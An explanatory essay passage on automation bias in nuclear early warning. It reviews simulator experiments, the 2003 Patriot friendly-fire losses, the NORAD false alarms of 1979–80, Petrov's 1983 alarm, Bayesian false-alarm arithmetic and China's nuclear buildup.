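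Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on software more than its reliability warrants, so deferring to a machine isn't always a bias. If a program identifies aircraft correctly 95 per cent of the time and an unaided officer manages 80 per cent, the officer should usually follow the program, even though doing so will sometimes lead to errors. The opposite bias, algorithm aversion, is rejecting software in favour of one's own judgement when the evidence favours the software. An experiment can therefore demonstrate either bias only if the experimenter knows how much trust was warranted. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, cite several studies in which people penalised algorithms more heavily than humans for errors.

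### The cockpit experiments

The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick dealt with this problem in a 1999 paper by giving people instruments that were never wrong. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed buttons when they passed points on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong, but the gauges and the map were always right.

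The aid gave the right prompt for 88 of the 100 events in the flights, no prompt for six, and a wrong instruction for six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, though a glance at the gauges or the map would have shown that each was wrong. Almost a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one person followed none.

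They did this even though they underrated the aid, guessing on average that its instructions were right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. People can evidently doubt a machine on a questionnaire and still obey it when using it. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

The aid still improved the overall score. It led to about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the rest. If every event counted equally and people kept trusting the aid to the same degree, it would be worth having until it failed on about a fifth of events. But events in nuclear warning don't count equally, so software could improve a warning centre's average accuracy and still make the one disastrous error more likely.

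Skitka then tested whether people ignore the other evidence or never look at it. Seventy students decided which of two aircraft engines to shut down when the computer indicated a problem with one and the gauges indicated a problem with the other. This time the question included how reliable each source was. The bias disappeared, and students generally chose the more reliable source. That suggests people make commission errors mainly because they stop checking other evidence once the machine has given an answer. Better displays might correct this.

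Two further scenarios showed a different bias, towards taking action. Sixty-one students, playing supervisors at a nuclear power plant, tended to follow whichever source called for an emergency shutdown, whether that was the computer or the gauges. The tendency was stronger when failing to shut down in a real emergency could release radiation. Another 69 students had to decide whether to stop a car that might have engine trouble. They also leaned towards acting, except when stopping meant pulling over in a dangerous part of town. It is hard to say whether this bias would make a nuclear launch more likely. A leader who mostly fears losing the missiles on the ground is like the plant supervisor and might lean towards launching, while one who mostly fears starting a war by mistake is more like the driver in a dangerous area and might not.

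Professional pilots did no better than students in one test. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the computer displayed a false engine-fire message. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. In a questionnaire afterward, they said that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose one. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. A warning officer who did the same might sincerely tell a superior that other evidence supported the computer's warning.

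### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, blames the Army for naively trusting the automatic mode and preparing its crews badly to supervise it. He had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper.

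The first aircraft was a British Tornado. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

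The Tornado's identification equipment had failed, although it seemed to its crew to be working (FlightGlobal, 2004). British ministers told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. They listed contributing factors including the wide criteria Patriot used to classify objects as anti-radiation missiles (Hansard, 2004). The battery was also working without its communications suite, which was still in transit. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* argues that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the loss, but that other systems might have prevented it if they had worked.

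The crew did check the machine's classification, but the check wrongly supported it, so this was not a clear-cut case of automation bias. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can hide the real causes of such errors and lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy. More scepticism might not have saved the Tornado, because the crew had so little other information.

The second loss, a US Navy F-18, happened after commanders had added a safeguard. They ordered batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but keep their launchers on standby, so that somebody would check before anything fired. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. There was a person in the loop, but Hawley thinks this officer either did not know or forgot that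 the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would fire at once. One launcher fired, and its interceptor found no ballistic missile where it was searching, so it homed in on the F-18.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That trust was well placed against missiles, since Patriots engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending and hit at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat. An error rate of one in a million would produce an average of two mistakes in two million opportunities. Nuclear warning has the same problem in an extreme form because every warning of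 a nuclear missile attack so far has been false.

The Army has since accepted that the system can be wrong. It increased oversight of firing decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley complained in 2017 that training was barely longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait in March 2026. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) noted days later that neither government had explained how it happened, so the incident is not yet evidence about automation.

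### A simulated crisis with North Korea

An undergraduate thesis brought this kind of experiment much closer to a nuclear decision. It put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's false report of an American attack. Each participant worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

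One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model specialised in military matters, though the researcher had manipulated the contents. One of these groups saw reasonable assessments in all four practice crises, while the other saw one that was absurdly high for a low-risk situation.

In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly calm, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67 per cent and recommended striking first. Of the people who had seen only reliable advice, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the AI fail.

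These percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, of whom 11, 3 and 4 would have launched. With groups this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 19 to 48 per cent after reliable advice, and from 3 to 23 per cent without AI. The difference between these rates was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain.

Believing the AI and launching on its advice are separate steps. Participants tended to launch once their own estimate of the danger passed about 61 per cent, so anyone who adopted the AI's estimate of 67 per cent would usually launch. By Ellsberg's rule, even a president who believed that estimate should wait if striking first would be more than 67 per cent as bad as being struck.

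The result also casts some doubt on Skitka's explanation, because these participants could see the contrary evidence. Perhaps 25 indicators were too many to weigh in under two minutes, so they relied on the AI's single number instead. Skitka's students also knew exactly how reliable each source was, while these participants had to guess.

About two-thirds of the participants reported no significant relevant expertise, and only one crisis tested the effect of bad advice. No group received the same advice from a human, so some of the effect may be deference to any confident adviser. The final test also didn't include a case where the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so people who had seen the AI fail may have learned to judge its advice better or just to ignore it. The thesis also reports runs of the same crises with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models launched more often after reliable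 advice, but they are long out of date.

### Who gives way, and to whom

Horowitz and Kahn's much larger study did compare human advice with a machine's. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The experimenters varied whether the adviser had completed "extensive testing and training" or was still in training, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

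Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. That understates how readily they deferred, because random advice on a two-way choice matches the first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the adviser shared, they switched in roughly 46 per cent of the cases where it disagreed.

People switched their answers most often for a human adviser when the adviser was fully trained, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even an unfinished algorithm to make fewer mistakes than an inexperienced analyst. These results make the lack of a human adviser in the North Korea experiment a serious gap.

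Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects deference, using an index built from quiz answers, general familiarity with AI, and experience of programming or using it. The predicted chance of people changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The estimate for the top of the index is based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got full marks on both quiz questions.

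About half the advice was right, so switching wasn't necessarily an error. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half the switches by those with little AI background corrected a mistake, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Knowledge of AI apparently helped them tell good advice from bad, which matters more than how often they took it.

### Three stages of trust

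Horowitz describes three stages in how trust may change across whole organisations as a technology matures. In the first stage, people expect more from a new technology than it can deliver, and automation bias is at its worst. Accidents and disappointments then lead to a trust gap, in which the technology improves but people trust it less than its performance warrants. Union generals in the American Civil War, for instance, preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loaders were mature. In the third stage, called calibration, experience brings expectations into line with performance.

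For nuclear forces, overconfidence could mean accepting a false alarm, or taking chances in a crisis because AI surveillance seems better than it is. A trust gap is also dangerous, because a military might reject software that would have given leaders enough time to discover that a warning was false. Hawley describes a similar problem in missile defence, where crews who supervise the automation too closely could be overwhelmed by a mass attack. Still, Horowitz thinks a small trust gap might be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against automation bias.

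Horowitz calls the model notional, and some technologies, such as DVD players, spread without inflated expectations. The model's order also differs from that in Horowitz and Kahn's survey, where people who knew least about AI were wary of it and those who knew a little were overconfident.

Warning officers may find it especially hard to calibrate their trust in nuclear warning software. Pilots can compare their instruments with what happens on thousands of flights. Warning officers can learn how often their software raises false alarms, but without real attacks they can't learn how often it would miss one. A software update may also change how the software fails, making experience with the old version a poor guide.

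### Do training, expertise and high stakes help?

Some obvious remedies have done little in the laboratory. In another experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, told some that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and showed half of them the word "Verify" next to each one. Neither the order, the prompt nor a second crew member significantly reduced errors, although the co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve. Teaching students about omission and commission errors cut the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but it did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

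Letting people see the machine fail looks more promising. In the North Korea experiment, one bad assessment during practice brought the launch rate back to roughly what it was without AI. Experiments with aids for supervising technical systems have also found that a failure changes behaviour more than a period of reliable performance does. But people may then distrust the machine too much, and trainers can only stage failures they have thought of. Hawley wants crews to practise on difficult, unfamiliar cases instead of rote drills, and to stay in the job long enough to become expert. Alberdi and colleagues caution that training does not address every cause of apparent over-reliance.

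Expertise in a task offers limited protection against deferring to a machine's wrong judgement. The pilots who shut down engines after a false fire message knew how to diagnose a fire, and wrong advice from software has made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately. A sense of responsibility may help, but it seems hard to impose. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may just have been more careful people.

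The evidence is mixed on whether high stakes make people defer less to machines. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as a decision became more important. Yet when Skitka's plant supervisors faced a possible release of radiation, they became more willing to act on the less reliable source. The Patriot crews knew that lives depended on their decisions but had very little time, and a nuclear crisis would also combine high stakes with time pressure.

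### From the laboratory to the warning centre

Warning officers, like the students in the flight simulator, monitor a system for rare events. After the Patriot losses, the general in charge of Army air defence training asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Officers have far more training than the students had, and more colleagues to consult. But they may also have years of good experience with a system, whereas participants in the North Korea experiment had four rounds. Future software might also combine thousands of signals that nobody could check in time.

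For these reasons, some automation bias would likely carry over to warning centres, but we can't infer how much from the laboratory percentages. Even without AI advice, almost 9 per cent of participants in the North Korea experiment launched a nuclear strike on weak evidence. Actual leaders would probably be much more reluctant, at least because they would be launching real missiles.

Heads of state also receive their information differently, probably through a senior officer's one-minute briefing, without ever seeing the software's output. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, a well-trained human adviser changed the most minds. A machine's error might therefore be more persuasive when a general repeats it, particularly if nobody in the room knows that a machine was involved, as Shanahan fears.

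## How could a false warning be taken for a real attack?

Even a very accurate sensor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of quiet days, or about once every three years. An officer who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. The answer depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability. Bayes' rule gives the calculation, with a vertical bar meaning "given":

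P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose the chance of an attack on any given day in calm times is 1 in 100,000. Ten million such days would include 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, so the chance that any given alarm signalled an attack would be about 1 per cent.

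If a crisis has raised the prior to 1 in 100, ten thousand such days would include 100 attacks and 99 true alarms, but only about ten false ones. An alarm from the same sensor would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack. That figure is only as accurate as the prior, so if the fear that raised the prior is exaggerated, the officer will badly overestimate the chance of attack even with correct arithmetic.

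A state that thinks AI has made its weapons easier to destroy may consider a surprise attack more likely. It will then find every alarm more convincing, even if its warning system hasn't changed.

People can also mistake the sensor's "99 per cent" for the chance of attack. It is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, and in calm times this mistake overstates the danger about a hundredfold. With the 80 per cent threshold from Ellsberg's model, it would give a leader a reason to launch when they would have waited had they read the alarm correctly.

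### Fewer missed attacks, more false alarms

American warning satellites look for the heat of a missile's engine and compare it with the heat of past launches. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Someone therefore has to decide how close a match must be to trigger an alarm, and that threshold sets Schelling's balance between missed attacks (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives).

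Suppose a frightened government loosens the threshold in the example, so that the sensor catches 99.9 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. It now misses one attack in 1,000 instead of one in 100, but false alarms come almost four times a year instead of once every three years. Each alarm is also less likely to be real, with about a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack in calm times and about a 50 per cent chance in the crisis. An officer still using the old figures would put the chance in the crisis at 91 per cent.

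A state that fears a surprise attack may still accept this trade, because an attack it fails to detect might destroy most of its weapons, while a false alarm usually means only some wasted fuel and lost sleep. But a false alarm is this harmless only if somebody catches it in time, and a policy of launching on warning leaves only minutes to do so.

The American warning system was set to be sensitive. According to Hart and Goldwater, it prompted 3,703 routine conferences between command posts in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in that period led to a higher-level "threat assessment conference", and none led to the final stage, which brings in the president.

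One of the four was a real launch of Soviet missiles during a training exercise. Another began when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile from a submarine. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he later said the call had made him wonder how to use his "remaining four or five minutes". Computer faults caused the other two.

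### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, which means checking for an attack with two different kinds of sensor, makes false alarms easier to catch, because whatever triggers a false alarm from a satellite should rarely trigger one from a radar. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both will do so on only one quiet day in a million. On a quiet day, alarms from both would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack, compared with 1 per cent for one alarm.

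Requiring two sensors to agree also raises the chance of missing a real attack. If each sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks, a system that requires both to agree will miss about 2 per cent.

The protection also disappears quickly if the sensors share errors.

| Evidence | Chance of attack, calm day | Chance of attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 91% |
| Two alarms, unrelated errors | 91% | 99.99% |
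| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 9% | 99% |
| Two alarms, all errors shared | 1% | 91% |

In the last row, the second alarm adds no evidence of an attack, because it would have sounded whenever the first one did. Sensors that work on different physical principles can still share errors if their data pass through the same computer.

Something like this happened on 9 November 1979, when screens at four American command posts showed an all-out Soviet attack. One post belonged to NORAD, the US–Canadian command responsible for missile warning. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes how missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. At least ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

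The attack on the screens was a simulation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow transferred it to the live display, and that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure. This corrects the common explanation, which Wright repeats, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake.

Four screens matched because they all showed the same false data. Officers discovered the error by bypassing the computer and asking the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that six minutes after the warning, satellite data had not confirmed an attack. Wright notes that relations with Moscow were fairly calm, so officers were sceptical from the start. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan within weeks, and officers might have found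 the same screens more convincing then.

The US government told its allies that staff had "almost immediately" recognised the data as spurious, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*. In private, the White House was less satisfied. President Carter complained that he should have heard about the incident immediately, according to the State Department's *National Security Policy*, a collection of documents from the time. The deputy national security adviser could not work out from the Pentagon's report what had happened.

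Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 alarm for a real attack. A realistic simulation contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so only someone who could look beyond the data would notice the mistake. The outcome would depend on where the false data entered the system. An AI that received only what was on the screens would probably have made the same mistake, but one with its own connection to each radar might have detected that the radars were reporting no missiles.

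### How sensor fusion can hide a shared error

In sensor fusion, software combines data from several sensors into one assessment. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis of Chinese research, Richter and Tom (2026) acknowledge that fusion can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor and keep the system working if one sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the combined result may not be able to tell whether both kinds of sensor detected a missile, or whether a very strong signal from one sensor outweighed the lack of a signal from another. With minutes to decide, officers may just accept an assessment that the software rates as high-confidence.

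As a remedy, Richter and Tom suggest keeping a separate assessment for each kind of sensor. But the software could reintroduce a shared error. For example, if developers trained the satellite and radar programs on the same simulated attacks, an unrealistic assumption in the simulation might affect both.

Developers have no real attacks to train an AI system on. Messmer (2025) warns in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that they also have little data from nuclear crises, so a system trained on other crises might misread the signals in a nuclear one.

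Simulated data can also distort the prior. If developers train a program on equal numbers of attack days and quiet days, so that it has enough attacks to learn from, it will learn that attacks happen on half of all days. With the error rates from the first example, it would put the chance of attack after an alarm at 99.9 per cent, although on a calm day the right answer is 1 per cent. Developers can correct for this if they know how often attacks happen, but nobody knows this for nuclear attacks. They would have to choose a figure, and the program's estimate would look like a measurement without showing that it depends on their choice.

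### The officer's check

A person who questions the alarm can reduce the risk, but how much depends on how often that person disagrees with the machine. Suppose two officers both forward every real alarm. The first also forwards one in ten false alarms, while the second, who trusts the machine more, forwards seven in ten. Both systems have a human in the loop, but the second sends seven times as many false alarms up the chain of command.

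A leader also learns much less from the second officer's agreement. In calm times, confirmation by the first officer raises the chance that an attack is under way from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, while confirmation by the second raises it to only about 1.4 per cent. A leader who didn't know which kind of officer was on duty could easily mistake deference to the machine for an independent judgment. Skitka's students in the flight simulator resembled the second officer.

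On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's bombers and land-based missiles, falsely showed two missiles coming from submarines, and the number soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first false signal, a Pentagon screen began to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 that had supposedly already hit, according to the Defense Department's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter.

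A faulty circuit caused the false warning. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check the lines, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. The circuit randomly changed some of those zeros to twos. NORAD's own screen received its data by a different route and showed nothing unusual.

Air Force staff told the senators that all the command posts had recognised the error within minutes. The sensors had detected no missiles, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed from post to post. Yet the alert took more than half an hour to end. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference triggered a standard response in the Pacific, where an airborne command post took off even though NORAD had already confirmed that nothing was coming.

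Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment again to try to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, a software change meant to catch it failed, and bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had been "in no way" close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data. The Defense Department later promised in a memo that there was "no chance" of an irreversible action based on ambiguous computer information. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks this confidence was unjustified because officers might have reacted more strongly if the alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. In 1985, GAO, the congressional audit office, found that NORAD's repairs had not stopped the false reports.

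The senators' conclusion seems right for 1980, but the random twos were easy to recognize as an error. An AI might produce a false picture of an attack with plausible numbers and show it to every command post. That would remove two of the three clues, and fusion might hide the third.

The Pentagon also worried about the opposite mistake. In the memo on the June alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause anyone to ignore a real one. Odom wanted to depend less on warning. His White House memo *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, written days after the alarms, recommended forces that could survive a very large attack, so that the president could take longer to respond than "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

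Precautions can themselves alarm a rival. After the 1979 incident, the Soviet leader, Brezhnev, complained privately to Carter that such a false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" (*Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1979). When journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and react in turn, setting off a chain reaction, an official couldn't promise that they wouldn't.

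### Petrov's five missiles

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov faced a more coherent false alarm on 26 September 1983. He commanded a bunker near Moscow where staff checked warnings from new Soviet satellites. The computer reported one American missile launch, then another, and eventually five.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think sunlight was the cause. The satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were in line at that moment. High clouds could have reflected enough sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor to resemble a missile's exhaust. As more clouds caught the light, the computer reported more launches. Five reports would have been overwhelming evidence of an attack if their errors had been unrelated, but the same alignment apparently caused all five.

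Petrov decided that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. His reasoning fits Bayes' rule. Suppose that tension had raised the chance that an alarm meant a real attack to 91 per cent, as in the first example, but that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles. If every false alarm would look like this one, the chance of attack falls to about 9 per cent. But Petrov's argument depended on an assumption about American plans. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* suggests that another officer might have interpreted five missiles as an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership.

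In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. Both satellites used infrared, but the same reflection would no longer produce a false signal in both.

Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, which probably overstates his role. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), for example, reports that only his doubts stopped the Soviets from firing back. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, and his superiors could have rejected the alarm themselves, perhaps when their radars showed nothing. Soviet forces were also then prepared mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, rather than on warning alone. Still, he judged the alarm correctly under pressure,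 and nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack.

### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

Petrov's alarm came when Soviet intelligence was looking for signs of a surprise attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was "not to miss" the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the speeches, notes that he had no evidence that NATO intended one. The resulting programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

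A February 1983 order gave KGB stations in the West lists of things to watch. Some, such as missile depots and the officials who would make a nuclear decision, might well have revealed a real attack. Others, such as blood bank supplies and the activities of church leaders, were very poor indicators. The order also warned that an attack might come under cover of an exercise.

The KGB also used a computer model. According to a 1990 report by the president's intelligence advisers, quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the model had more than 40,000 weighted elements, and the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare.

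Such a search can make many weak signs look like strong evidence. Suppose each of ten signs is twice as likely during preparations for war as in ordinary times, and the prior chance of attack is 1 in 100. If the signs are independent, seeing all ten doubles the odds ten times and raises the chance to about 91 per cent. But if a single military exercise produced all ten, they count as only about one sign, and the chance is about 2 per cent. A model that added up weighted indicators could easily fail to distinguish the two cases.

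In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons and would naturally have produced many warning signs at once. In its scenario, according to the National Security Archive (2016), commanders requested and received permission for a limited nuclear strike, then escalated when the strike failed.

Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that Soviet forces responded by loading fighter-bombers in East Germany with nuclear bombs and putting them on 24-hour alert. American intelligence saw Soviet preparations, but Air Force general Leonard Perroots recommended that American forces not respond in kind. Soon afterwards, the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, warned publicly that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real preparations for an attack.

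Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* notes that some rank it second only to the Cuban Missile Crisis, while others see it as much less dramatic. A 1997 CIA study considered the theory that the war scare was Soviet propaganda, but found genuine fear more likely. The 1990 report, as quoted by The World, concluded that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".

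The National Security Archive argues that the Soviet war scare was real, but it found no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Andropov told East Germany's security minister that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one, then added, "Maybe I am wrong." He seems to have thought a surprise attack was unlikely but still likely enough to worry about. Someone with that view might find a false alarm much more convincing than someone who dismissed the idea would.

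### Could AI expose false alarms?

Better software might prevent some of these mistakes. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites scholars who think AI could stabilise relations between nuclear powers, for instance by making warnings more accurate and giving leaders more time. Messmer sees the same potential benefit, and Lin thinks AI might resolve conflicting signals faster.

AI could improve accuracy enough to more than make up for people's deference to it. Suppose it cut false alarms from one in 1,000 days without an attack to one in 100,000, and missed no more attacks than before. An officer who believed every alarm would pass on a false one once in 100,000 such days. With the old sensor, the sceptical officer who rejected nine in ten false alarms would pass one on every 10,000 days.

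A military would find it hard to prove that the software was this good. To be 95 per cent confident of such a low false-alarm rate from live operation alone, it would need about 300,000 quiet days without a false alarm, or more than 800 years. Developers could test the software on decades of stored sensor data, but those records might not include the kind of unusual reflection or software fault that causes the next false alarm.

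AI might be more useful for finding reasons to doubt an alarm than for deciding whether it is real. A program could check whether all the kinds of sensor show the same thing, whether the data match what the radar stations sent, and whether an exercise is under way. Some of these checks do not require AI. After June 1980, NORAD added a screen that showed what it was sending to other command posts, and told Strategic Air Command's duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds, under most conditions, before alerting crews. AI could make similar comparisons across many more channels, and officers could check any mismatch it reported by telephoning the radar site.

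The time savings would be smaller. In Blair's timeline, faster analysis of the satellite data could save at most about three minutes. That would still help a president with so little time to think, but a president who wanted radar confirmation would have to wait for it as before.

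## How has the fear changed the way nuclear forces are built and kept ready?

A state that fears a surprise attack can build more missiles, hide them better, prepare to fire them sooner, or automate more of the work. On automation, Horowitz proposes that a state will take greater risks with AI the less it trusts its second strike.

AI may offer a faster response, or drones that can patrol for months, but it may also fail unexpectedly. A state whose submarines would survive any attack has little reason to accept that risk, because it gains little from responding faster, but a state that could lose its whole arsenal in half an hour might accept it. Horowitz adds that such a state would be more tempted if its conventional forces were weak, because it might have to rely on its nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

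Horowitz thinks it is too early to test this properly, because militaries have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. Autocrats may also want AI because it reduces the number of people between the leader and the launch who could join a coup or quietly disobey. Russia, China and North Korea are all autocracies with some reason to doubt their second strike, so if they took more risks with AI than the United States, either that doubt or fear of disloyalty could explain it.

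A frightened state might also respond without using AI. According to SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), fear of being left behind in AI might push a state to diversify its nuclear forces or adopt launch on warning, as well as to automate more.

### China's larger force

According to researchers at the US National Defense University, China for decades kept a small, secretive nuclear force at low readiness and aimed it at cities. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) traces this approach to the country's first leaders. Zhou Enlai said in 1957 that the force "should not be large", and Mao told the Soviet ambassador a year later that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany.

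In 2019 China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. Zhang estimates that it now has about 620, while Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*. Since 2020 China has also built about 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields.

Most of the public detail comes from the report on China's forces that the Pentagon must send Congress every year, most recently the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025). The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but it also found that production slowed in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of the new silos. China has probably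 made only about half of the warheads it will eventually assign to its silo missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

Even empty silos could help China, because an attacker who can't tell which ones hold missiles has to target them all. At two warheads per silo, that would take 640 warheads, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 the United States has deployed.

A larger force also makes missile defence less useful to an attacker, for reasons that do not depend on AI. Suppose China had 40 single-warhead missiles able to reach the United States, and an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of them. Four would survive. If the United States fired four interceptors at each, with the 55 per cent hit rate that pimpale assumes, it would have about an 85 per cent chance of stopping all four. With 360 missiles, 36 would survive. The United States has 44 interceptors,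 so it could fire four at only 11 of them, and at least 25 would get through.

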